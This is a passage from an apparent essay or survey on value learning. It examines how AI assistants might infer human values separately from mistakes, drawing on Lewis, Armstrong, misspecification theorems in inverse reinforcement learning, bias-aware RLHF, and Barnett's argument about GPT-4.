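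Lewis also explains why the principles have authority. He thinks common sense contains a rough theory of persons that defines what a desire is, so something counts as Karl's system of desires only if it more or less fits that theory. Russell's point about the word "preference" is the same. On this view, describing Kasparov as backwards misuses the word "want", so an observer can dismiss the description without evidence.

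But Lewis's principles can conflict, as in his example of a compulsive thief. The thief steals again and again, so Rationalization suggests that he wants to steal. Charity suggests that he wants what most of us want, which includes not being a thief. No account of him satisfies both principles fully, and different compromises between them attribute different desires to him. Lewis accepts that the thief's desires may be indeterminate, but he refuses to accept that two different accounts could both fit every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he writes, this would only show that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

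That may be reasonable for a philosopher to believe, but it is not much use to an engineer, who needs the missing constraints themselves. The thief is a problem for an engineer too, because an assistant that plans his day must either steer him away from the shops or not, even if there is no fact about what he wants.

Another difficulty is that charitable interpretation depends on the interpreter. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret the same woman, Karla, differently. They mainly argue against Lewis's hope that decision theory could make the Rationalization Principle precise. In the version of the theory he relied on, Karla's preferences generally fix only the product of how likely she thinks something is and how much she wants it. A probability of 0.4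 and a value of 10 give the same product as a probability of 0.8 and a value of 5. So even if her preferences are perfectly consistent, they may not reveal which of two events she thinks is more likely. Other versions of the theory avoid this problem, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that they either demand more consistency than real people have or rely on information that the interpreter couldn't get from physical facts alone.

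They are arguing about whether physical facts settle mental ones, a deeper question than an engineer has to answer. Davidson thought the leftover indeterminacy was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade. Some of it surely is, but two accounts that disagree about what Karla thinks will happen differ in more than their units, and an assistant could easily act differently on each.

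Lewis (1983) later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as though Karl were the only being of his kind. Comparing Karl with other people could help value learning, because an observer who assumes that people reason in mostly the same ways can look for errors they all make. But comparison would not remove the need for an assumption, because the hypothesis that people act by rote and want nothing fits a whole population's behaviour as well as it fits one man's.

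### Two bits and what they leave

Readers of Armstrong's argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum, tried to specify the ordinary assumptions. One proposed that the planner should be much better than chance at getting what the reward function values, and that it should be quick to compute. Another argued that a few obvious constraints like these already make it impossible to assign people arbitrary values. This commenter had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich, rather than stabbing themselves in the stomach. An interpretation on which people want the opposite of what they do implies that the commenter wanted to be stabbed, and one on which people want nothing implies that the commenter didn't care. The commenter thought this one observation was enough to rule out both kinds of interpretation, along with many other harmful reward functions. The commenter added that nobody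 knows a person's full policy anyway, so some uncertainty about values would remain even without the theorem, which might add only a little.

Armstrong agreed that two bits are enough to remove the degenerate pairs, but he expects other pairs, almost as degenerate, to fit the new information. Suppose we add that people have preferences and are neither always right nor always wrong. That still allows a reading in which the tea drinker is perfectly rational except on one Tuesday in March. We could exclude this reading by requiring more mistakes, but then we would have to say which of her actions were mistakes. Armstrong thinks that an observer who has added enough information to exclude every bad reading has in effect supplied the right answer.

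Each side is right about something, as a small example shows. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two options, and we somehow know that exactly five were mistakes. There are 75,287,520 ways to pick the five, and each gives a different list of what the person wanted. If we assume minimal rationality, and 80 of the choices were too easy to get wrong, the five mistakes must be among the other 20, which leaves 15,504 possibilities. This assumption removes more than 99.9% of the possibilities, so the commenter is right that a constraint can discard a whole class at once. But picking out one of the remaining 15,504 takes almost 14 more bits of information, all about the 20 choices that minimal rationality does not cover.

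Fourteen bits is not much information, and people may not have to supply all of it by hand. An assumption like "people seldom want what they always regret" applies to everyone, so nobody would have to write it separately for each person. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a broad source of such assumptions. People value most things because those things lead to something else. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

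The paper gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome is whatever value it has in itself plus the difference it makes, in the person's own estimation, to other things the person values. Suppose that Miriam puts the value of catching flu at −10 and of avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is

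(−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5

A system that knew the woman's beliefs and her attitude to flu could predict that she would want the vaccination without seeing her get one. If a proposed value serves nothing else a person cares about, an observer also has some reason to suspect a mistake. That would count against many of the nearly degenerate readings, including the one in which the woman is perfectly rational but wanted something strange one Tuesday.

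De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a person's wants should count as they are or as they would be if the person knew better. Suppose a man values smoking because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health, and would otherwise not smoke. An AI system could learn from the structure of his values where the false belief enters, but it would not know whether to help him get cigarettes until someone decided which wants count.

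The exchange on LessWrong also shows how hard it is to write down an ordinary assumption. Armstrong asked the commenter to state the constraints explicitly, and the commenter proposed a rule for scoring pairs of planners and reward functions. A pair would score well if it predicted the person's behaviour, if its reward function also favoured what the person did, and if both parts were simple. The rule would give the most weight to correct predictions and a simple reward function.

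The rule can go wrong for a man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day, or 7,300 a year, and wishes he didn't. Scoring each cigarette +1 instead of −1 in his reward function adds 14,600 points a year to the part of the rule that rewards agreement with his behaviour, while the description of his values and biases stays about as complex. However little weight the agreement part carries, a long enough record will lead to the conclusion that he wants to smoke. The commenter meant the rule as a first attempt and expected to have to patch it, but the problem comes from the ordinary assumption that people mostly want what they do.

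The assumption that people do better than chance has a similar weakness. Another participant asked what would happen if human actions were, for reasons nobody yet understands, making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that had to treat people as competent would infer that they wanted that future.

### The three-button agent

So far the readings that minimal rationality excludes have all been silly, but Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* has an example with several sensible readings. An agent can press button 0 or button 1, and an outside observer can press button X. The agent's entire program is to start by pressing button 0 on every turn, switch to the other button whenever the observer presses X, and shut off after a fixed number of turns.

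Perhaps the agent values pressing button 0, and X is like coercive brain surgery that makes it act against its values. Perhaps it values pressing button 1, and X frees it from a social obligation. Or it may always act rationally, and X changes which button it enjoys. The table shows what is at stake if the agent runs for ten turns and each press of a valued button is worth 1.

| What the observer does | If it values button 0 | If it values button 1 | If X changes what it enjoys |
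| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never presses X | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Presses X once, before the first turn | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Presses X once, after the fourth turn | 4 | 6 | 10 |

An observer who wants to help the agent should avoid pressing X in the first case and press it immediately in the second, and a wrong guess loses everything. In the third case, pressing X makes no difference.

Minimal rationality alone can't tell us whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in values. Pressing one button is as easy as pressing the other, so an agent that valued button 0 would be failing at an obvious choice on every turn after X. Minimal rationality therefore favours the reading on which X changes what the agent enjoys, because only then does the agent choose correctly throughout. But applied to a human being, the same reasoning would imply that someone who behaves differently after forced brain surgery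 has simply acquired new tastes. To avoid that conclusion, we have to say that choices after the surgery don't count as evidence of what the person really values. Most people would say so, but they would be relying on a judgement about surgery that isn't part of minimal rationality.

Several readers thought the example proved nothing about people. One compared the agent to a retractable pen, which leaves marks until someone presses its button, and asked what the pen's preferences were. Another thought a thermostat was more like a person than the agent was. Armstrong replied that the agent was an illustration, not a proof, and that many human values do shift with circumstances whose importance is unclear. He also discussed one reader's example of a chess program that tries to keep its bishops. Keeping them might be one of its goals, or its only goal might be to win, with a fault that makes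 it overrate bishops.

The readers have a point, since an observer has far more evidence about a person than about this agent. One of them suggested using the fact that people learn. A small child offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket the first time and cry. If by the fiftieth time the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that it prefers cupcakes, without assuming that it was rational at the start. Treating early choices as experiments and later ones as evidence works well in this case, but it works badly for cigarettes, which people also choose more reliably with practice.

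### A hundred dollars today

A person's choices about money can show the same ambiguity with ordinary human motives. Take a woman with the time preferences of the walker in Evans and colleagues' simulated town, who refuses to wait an extra day for $10 more when the money is available now, but accepts the wait when both payments are a month away. One simple model fits both choices. She counts money today at its full value and multiplies any later sum by a present-bias factor of 0.85, however long the delay:

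- $100 today against $110 tomorrow: 100 > 0.85 × 110 = 93.5
- $110 in 31 days against $100 in 30: 0.85 × 110 = 93.5 > 0.85 × 100 = 85

The model predicts the same choices whether her impatience is a mistake or a value. If it is a mistake, a dollar is worth the same to her whenever it arrives, and her planner undervalues anything that isn't immediate. If it is a value, she cares more about having money now than later, and her planner simply picks the option with the highest score.

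| Choice | What she picks | Best for her if impatience is a mistake | Best for her if impatience is a value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 or a lump of coal, both today | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $110 or $100, both today | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| $200 tomorrow or $100 today | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| $110 in 31 days or $100 in 30 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| $110 tomorrow or $100 today | $100 | $110 | $100 |

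Both readings pass the obvious-choice test, because she gets all the easy decisions right on either of them. Counting the last decision as easy too, on the grounds that $110 is plainly more than $100, would make the test treat impatience as a value by definition. Russell can't have meant this, because he lists myopia and weakness of will among the ways people fall short of rationality.

Suppose an assistant manages her money and must choose between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. It should wait for the $110 if her impatience is a mistake, but take the $100 if it is a value. Wrongly taking the $100 costs her $10, and wrongly waiting costs her the equivalent of $6.50. With one such offer a week, the wrong policy would cost her $520 or $338 a year. These sums are modest, but the same pattern could apply to her pension or her health.

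There are also readings in between. Her values might discount later money by a factor v, and her planner might mistakenly discount it further by a factor b. Her choices fix only the product:

v × b = 0.85

If v is 0.95, then $110 tomorrow is really worth $104.50 to her and the assistant should wait. If v is 0.88, it is worth only $96.80 and the assistant should take the cash. The right action changes at about 0.91, and the assistant can't learn whether v is above or below that from offers of this kind, however many she responds to. Karla's preferences left the same kind of uncertainty because they determined only the product of a probability and a value.

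The assistant could ask her, but her answer may depend on the day. Suppose she has chosen the $110 in 31 days. Today she would like the assistant to hold her to that choice, since she now values it at $93.50 and the $100 at only $85. On day 30 she will want to switch to the $100, since it will then be available immediately. If impatience is a mistake, the assistant should refuse to let her switch, but if it is a value, someone still has to decide whether her preference today outweighs her preference on day 30. Russell's broader proposal, that a machine uncertain about what people want should defer to them, raises the same question of which day's instructions to follow.

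### Looking inside the brain

One might hope that neuroscience could settle the rest by finding the 0.85 in her brain. Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge an observer could have about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowledge of the policy. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm, so the observer can follow each step and see which parts feed into which. Structured white-box knowledge adds what the parts mean, so the observer also knows which part holds beliefs, which holds preferences, and which selects actions.

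Working out which algorithm produces a person's behaviour is very different from working out which preferences that algorithm contains. Many algorithms produce the same behaviour, but Armstrong thinks that simplicity is a good guide for choosing among them, and a brain scan would be better still. Neither is enough to identify the preferences, because the parts of a brain aren't labelled, as in the case of Alice the poker player. Perhaps no part even deserves the label "preferences". One reader suggested that preferences might instead be something observers calculate from many parts of the program.

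Complete white-box knowledge of the three-button agent doesn't settle which of the three readings is right. Its program is only a few lines long, and all three still fit it. Lewis, too, gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl but still needed principles for interpreting him. In the original post about the buttons, Armstrong allows that we might learn more from the wiring of a human brain than from behaviour, but only with extra assumptions.

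With such assumptions, a scan could be very useful. Suppose it found a circuit in the woman's brain that multiplies later sums by 0.85. That alone would not show whether the circuit belonged to her values or her biases. But one of the rules Armstrong suggests for labeling them is that preferences normally change much more slowly than beliefs. An observer might extend this rule to biases. If her factor fell to 0.7 whenever she was hungry and rose to 0.95 after a good night's sleep, we would have some reason to call at least part of the discount a bias. If it had stayed at 0.85 for 20 years, it would look more like something she values. The rule is plausible, and it narrows the range for v. But under this rule, a smoker's craving that had lasted 20 years would count as a value, even if the smoker had spent all that time trying to quit.

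## How much a wrong model of human error distorts the inferred values

No assistant will have a perfect model of human error, but it might have one that is roughly right. Suppose the woman who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because she discounts later money by a factor of 0.85, is impatient entirely by mistake. If an assistant estimates her planner's factor at 0.87, it will infer that her values also discount later money a little, by a factor of 0.85 / 0.87, or about 0.98. It will then value tomorrow's $110 at about $107 and rightly wait for it. If it estimates the planner's factor at 0.95, it will value the $110 at about $98 and wrongly take the $100 today.

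In this example, the damage grows in proportion to the error in the assistant's human model, which is its set of assumptions about how a person's values lead to choices. Researchers call this kind of error misspecification. If the damage were always proportional to the error, a roughly correct model would be good enough for all but close decisions. Two groups have studied whether it is, and their conclusions seem to be opposites.

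### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result covers any task with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any human model an observer assumes and any actions it has recorded, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward function is far from the one the observer will infer. "Far" means that the squared distance between their parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between the parameters of any two candidate reward functions.

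In their example, a person chooses any number from 0 to 1, which we can think of as the setting of a dimmer switch. A hidden parameter θ is near 0 if she likes dim light and near 1 if she likes bright light. The observer assumes she is noisily rational, and she is, except that when θ is below 0.001 she has an inexplicable weakness for a narrow range of settings at the very top. The observer sees her make a single choice, at the very top, and infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0. The range can be as narrow as we like, so the person and the model can be almost identical.

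Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice, because the person's quirk would have to coincide exactly with the actions that the observer happened to record. That would hardly ever be true of someone who liked dim light.

Their optimistic result is that, under a certain condition,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameters θ̃, compared with the true ones θ\*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the person's real choice probabilities π\* differ from the assumed ones π̃. The formula averages this divergence over the situations the person meets. If a better human model halves the average divergence, the limit on the expected squared error halves too.

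The condition is strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, it means that as a reward keeps growing, the person's tendency to take an action can't fall and then rise again. That seems safe to assume when someone is choosing ice cream, since making chocolate more rewarding won't make a chocolate lover choose vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation puzzle in which a sensible walker violates the condition. Going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so an observer who sees the walker go up is left with two separate ranges of possible values for θ.

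The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. In one of their simulated worlds a walker has five possible actions, the goal is worth 3, and the human model has a discount factor of 0.98, which means that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 2%. If the walker's real factor is 0.97, their formula for this kind of error limits the mismatch in behaviour to

2 × 5 × 3 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.03) = 500

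The candidates for θ ran from 1 to 4, so the squared error could not exceed 9 even without the guarantee. The guarantee therefore adds nothing unless c is above 111.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated walkers on three small grids, each with a distant goal, a nearer resting place worth 1, and lava. Every move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some walkers underestimated that chance and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed neither bias and had to infer what the goal was worth. Small mismatches in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value, and the error grew less than proportionally with the mismatch.

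The researchers then turned to Lunar Lander, a video game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how the pilot flew. The researchers first tested simulated pilots who misjudged their thrust or were still learning, then recorded ten real people and trained a program to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred location became more accurate as the researchers shifted the observer's model of the pilot from a near-perfect one towards the imitation of real people.

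These results are encouraging, but the tasks were easy. The observer had only one number to infer, and all ten people were trying to reach the pad, so crashing short of it was clearly a mistake. The proof of the optimistic result also assumes that the data would identify a single reward function if the observer had the true human model. Hong and colleagues do not examine when this assumption holds, because they regard that question as separate from sensitivity to error.

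### Which errors noisy rationality can absorb

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a stricter standard. They asked which kinds of misspecification still let an observer with unlimited data infer exactly the right reward function. "Right" can mean either that the inferred function has the same best policies as the true one or that it ranks all policies in the same order. Their theorems give the following results for an observer that assumes noisy rationality.

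| How the person departs from the human model | Right best policies guaranteed? | Right ranking guaranteed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses more or less reliably than assumed (a different β) | Yes | Yes |
| Errs in some other pattern, but takes the best action most often in every situation | Yes | No |
| Takes a worse action most often in some situations | No | No |
| Discounts the future at a different rate | No | No |
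| Has different beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

The second row shows that people's errors can have a lot of structure without spoiling the best policy that the standard model infers. The missing guarantee in the last column matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose a woman likes tea best, then cocoa, then coffee, but she takes coffee more often than cocoa because it is at the front of the shelf. An assistant that uses the standard model will correctly buy tea, but if the shop runs out of tea, it will buy coffee instead of cocoa.

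In the third row, systematic bias distorts the inferred values. Suppose a man would rather go to the gym than watch television, but out of habit he watches television seven evenings out of ten. Under noisy rationality, β times the difference in reward equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that he prefers television by 0.85, and one who assumes β = 10 infers that he prefers it by 0.085. No positive β gives a preference for the gym, so assuming more noise can't correct for the habit.

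Noisy rationality requires the best action to be the most frequent one in every situation. This is more demanding than Russell's minimal rationality, which requires people to choose well only where the choice is obvious. Still, noisy rationality does far better than the older assumption that people always act optimally, which Skalse and Abate proved tolerates no misspecification.

### How a tiny error can be enough

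Skalse and Abate expected in their earlier paper that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct values, but left the question for later. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means that they are more or less unrelated. If the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true if the observer is slightly wrong about what the person expects an action to lead to.

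Suppose that insulating her loft would cost a woman $9,050 now and save her $10,000 next year. Her yearly discount factor is 0.90, so the saving is worth $9,000 to her and she declines. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.91 values the saving at $9,100 and thinks she has turned down a gain of $50. To explain this, it infers that something else about the work bothers her by at least $50, perhaps having builders in the house. It may then turn away builders offering a free repair worth $30 to her.

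The assistant's error is $100, which is the difference between the two discount factors, 0.01, multiplied by the delayed sum of $10,000. If the delayed sum had been $100, the error would have been $1. The proof lets the sums grow without limit. If we add 0.90x to the reward for one step and subtract x from the reward for the next, someone who discounts by 0.90 won't change her behaviour, because the two amounts cancel. With a discount factor of 0.91, they leave −0.01x, which outweighs everything else she cares about if x is large enough.

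An observer who is wrong about a person's beliefs could infer the opposite of what that person wants. Skalse and Abate show this using a pair of reward functions like these. Imagine a slippery floor on which a step to the right is equally likely to end straight to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and the other gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so a walker who thinks the floor is slippery behaves the same way under either, even if it is actually dry. On a dry floor, a step to the right always goes straight, which earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

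Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. A reward function that puts tea 0.001 above coffee is numerically very close to one that puts coffee 0.001 above tea, though the two favour opposite drinks. Doubling every number in a reward function changes it a lot numerically without changing any preference. The objection is sound, because what an assistant does depends on the ranking. But Skalse and Abate's measure ignores how strongly a person cares. If her values covered only those two drinks, reversing them would count as the maximum error even though she would barely notice.

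Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the worst case and the usual case. In Skalse and Abate's framework, a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to void a guarantee, as they point out. They suggest that restricting the candidate reward functions could remove the bad pairs, but the restriction must not exclude the person's real values. Ruling out enormous rewards that almost cancel would be reasonable for most daily choices, but much less so for pensions, mortgages and major surgery, where people accept a large loss at one time for a large benefit at another. Estimates of how fast people discount the future also vary widely, so an assistant that handles such decisions could easily use an estimate that is wrong by more than 0.01.

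### A bias that choices never reveal

Biechy and colleagues show that it is sometimes impossible for an assistant to detect a bias and then correct for it, though this is less of a problem than it sounds.

Suppose a woman chooses between two cafés. The first serves a good meal 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Her perception is imperfect in a fixed way. She registers a good meal as good with probability u = 0.9, and a bad meal as good with probability v = 0.2. If a café's true success rate is μ, the rate she perceives is

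ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For the first café this is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and for the second it is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Now compare her with an unbiased diner in another town, where the cafés really do succeed 76% and 55% of the time. Both diners learn by Thompson sampling, a standard method in which they draw a plausible success rate for each café from their current beliefs and go to the one with the higher draw. On any visit to the first café, each has a 76% chance of registering a good meal. If they start with the same beliefs, their beliefs and choices will therefore always follow the same probabilities, and an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which diner is biased. Biechy and colleagues checked this with simulated users in six settings. After 500 choices, their classifiers were right between 49.5% and 50.3% of the time.

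But the assistant may not need that information. The gap between the perceived rates is the true gap multiplied by u − v, so the perceived ranking matches the true one whenever u is greater than v.

| Perception | First café (truly 0.80) | Second café (truly 0.50) | Better café, as she perceives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u = 0.9, v = 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | First |
| u = 0.5, v = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
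| u = 0.3, v = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Second |

In the first row, the assistant should recommend the first café whether she is biased or not. The ambiguity is permanent, but it fails the action test. It would pass if she had an alternative that her perception didn't affect. For example, if a reliable record showed that cooking at home worked out 78% of the time, the first café would really be better, but her perceived rate of 76% for the café would suggest staying at home.

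The ranking reverses only when v is greater than u, so that she registers bad meals as good more often than she does good ones. It is odd to call this a bias, because if she keeps enjoying meals that a critic would send back, most people would say that she has different tastes. For a medicine, "bias" would be the natural word, because whether the infection has cleared doesn't depend on her impression. The formula is the same in both cases, so someone has to decide whose standard of success counts.

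Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, a user who has become confident in an option tends to register its failures as successes, and so may keep choosing it. In a simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds, and many never left an inferior option.

The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. If the observer secretly makes the favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user keeps choosing it. An observer who could also force the user to keep choosing that option identified the bias with 95% accuracy after about 16 rounds. An observer who had to wait for the user to choose it freely needed about 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

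However, the test can't detect a fixed bias with v = 0, because both kinds of user then register every forced failure as a failure. Nobody has yet established whether confirmation bias could be detected from choices alone. The experiments had no human users, and Biechy and colleagues say that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real ones and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. Even a successful test would show only that a user had kept going after repeated failures. This may be self-deception, or the user may have another reason to continue, as when a diner returns after sixteen bad meals because she is fond of the owner.

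### Learning the bias along with the values

Instead of assuming a particular bias, researchers can infer it, as Evans and colleagues did for the walker who is tempted by donuts. They considered many possible walkers, with different tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of random error. Some were naive about their own weakness, while others were sophisticated and took a longer route to avoid the donut shop. Within fixed limits, they initially treated every value of each of these features as equally plausible.

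When a walker headed for the vegetarian café and ended up with a donut, the program inferred that the walker was either very erratic or naive. A naive walker must prefer the café to the donut, or they would have had no reason to set out for it. But the preference can't be very strong, or they wouldn't have chosen the donut. So a mistake can reveal something about a person's values if the observer knows what kind of mistake it is.

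Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations of the walks. Most favoured explanations based on temptation, either giving in to it or avoiding it, as the program did. The walkers weren't real and had no true preferences, so agreement with human judges was the only available standard. The agreement shows that people share assumptions about a simple and familiar weakness. The judges could also consider that a walker just wanted variety, but the program couldn't, because its walkers had fixed tastes. It separated values from mistakes only within the possibilities its designers had listed.

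*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that a known bias can help an observer infer a person's values. In one of its examples, a walker near a hole can try for either of two rewards. A rational walker moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about which is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. As Hong and colleagues summarise the paper, an observer who knows the type of irrationality can infer more than it would from a perfectly rational person. An observer who wrongly assumed that the optimist was rational would have to attribute the risky move to chance, and would lose the information in it.

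Hard decisions can help for a similar reason. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which studies yes-or-no choices made with incomplete information, proves that preferences are easier to identify when the outcomes are more uncertain. A doctor who treats patients with a 99% chance of an illness and sends home those with a 1% chance may think that missing the illness is 90 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, or only a ninetieth as bad. If she starts treating at a 20% chance, she must think it is 4 times as bad, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

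The paper also shows that uncertain decisions can reveal exact preferences even when the person doesn't decide optimally. By Theorem 1, any result like this requires some assumption about the person's errors. For example, a doctor who starts treating when the real risk of illness reaches 20% may think that a missed illness is four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, or she may think that both mistakes are equally bad but overestimate the 20% risk as 50%. Russell's easy choices show which of two things a person prefers, but they reveal little about how she trades one off against the other. Close calls reveal more about that, but we would also expect her to make the most mistakes in them.

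Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried the more ambitious approach of learning a person's whole planner from demonstrations, without a list of biases. They used a differentiable planner, a planning program that can be trained like a neural network. Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planning algorithm with a trainable one. They recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

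That loss may shrink as trainable planners improve, but better engineering won't remove the need for assumptions. Hong and colleagues describe the method as using demonstrations from several similar tasks. This helps only if the person errs in the same way in all of them, which is an assumption about people. Using several tasks also doesn't rule out the reversed pair, since reversing the planner and every reward function fits all the demonstrations equally well. To rule it out, the observer must know the true reward in at least one task or assume that the person is reasonably competent.

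### Adjusting for bias in human feedback

In work from May 2026, Horter and colleagues bring this problem to the training of chatbots. In place of one fixed β for all feedback, they give each comparison its own, depending on how biased the chosen answer looks to a language model that acts as a judge. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability of bias, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and has almost full influence on the training. One with D = 0.9 gets 0.02 and has almost none.

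Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to provoke well-known biases. In the best-known question, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated human feedback in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. In the larger of their two tests, with 2,900 questions, the chatbot answered 42.4% correctly before training on this feedback. Training with a fixed β reduced that to about 1.8%, while the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

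The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types it recognised more than 85% of the time, the chatbot's accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which the judge was close to guessing, accuracy rose by one point at most. For some types, the judge could tell the two answers apart but tended to call the wrong one biased. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each type, which showed when to reverse the judge's scores. These few labels were enough to determine the sign, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved simplicity cannot reliably do, but someone had to know the right answers to write them.

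The Linda problem has a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's values. Most of the other experiments also had a right answer, because the researchers decided in advance what the simulated person wanted. The impatient saver makes the same choices whether her impatience is a mistake or a value. If researchers simulated her, a method that treats impatience as a mistake would be right only if they had decided it was one. Such a test can show whether a method finds the bias that the researchers put in, but not whether they would be right to call the same behaviour a bias in a real person.

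Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend this by saying they do it only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is persuasive for errors in judging probability but weaker for the sunk-cost fallacy, which is also in their data. Someone who sits through a dull concert because the ticket was expensive may be reasoning badly, or may hate waste.

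Another option is to change the people instead of the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) ran three studies to see whether people could learn to express their preferences in the way a training method assumes. They showed participants the quantities that the assumed model relies on, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. All three approaches brought people's answers closer to the model. The aim was to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves, which the experimenters could easily check because they had told participants what to value. Outside the laboratory, a change in someone's answers after such training could reflect better reasoning or new values, so an observer would face the same problem as with button X on the three-button agent.

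## What language models know about human values and mistakes

Every method described so far for separating values from biases has needed someone to tell the system something about people. Evans and colleagues listed the weaknesses a walker might have, and Horter and colleagues labelled 20 examples of each type of bias. Language models could make this work unnecessary because they learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people say what they want, regret what they did and explain one another's behaviour. On the optimistic view, a model trained on this writing also absorbs the assumptions people use to interpret each other. Nobody would then have to write down the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour.

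This view is compatible with Theorem 1. Writing is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it too, and some planner could account for every expression of regret as insincere. But someone who writes "I reached for the sugar and got the salt" has told us which action was the mistake, and hardly anyone would object to a system that treated that statement as true.

The claim that a model "knows human values" can mean several things, however, and they call for different evidence.

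| What the model might know | Example | What would confirm the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people choose | Will the impatient saver take $100 today or $110 tomorrow? | Her choice |
| What people commonly count as a mistake | Did the tea drinker want salt in her tea? | Agreement among people who know her |
| Who is right in a contested case | Is the saver's impatience a mistake? | Nothing that everyone accepts |

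A model can be certain that the saver will take the $100 without having any view about whether she is making a mistake.

### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

The best-known version of the optimistic view concerns OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett addressed it to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written a story in which you wish for your mother to get away from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. The wish left out almost everything you cared about, including her health, and Yudkowsky argued that a complete wish would have to be extremely long.

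Barnett argues that GPT-4 made this part of the problem look much easier. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good, and usually get a sensible answer. He concludes that programmers have something close to an explicit function for scoring outcomes, which they could connect to another system. He would consider such a function adequate if it were "about as good as humans". He is claiming more than that GPT-4 understands people, which he agrees MIRI always expected of advanced AI, but he doesn't claim that it cares about them.

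A reader summarised the argument in terms of description length, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. Specifying human values from scratch may take a very long program, but a program that queries GPT about what is good is very short. If this works, Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible pair is complicated matters much less in practice. The pair could be as complicated as they think and still be easy to specify, because the language model would already contain it.

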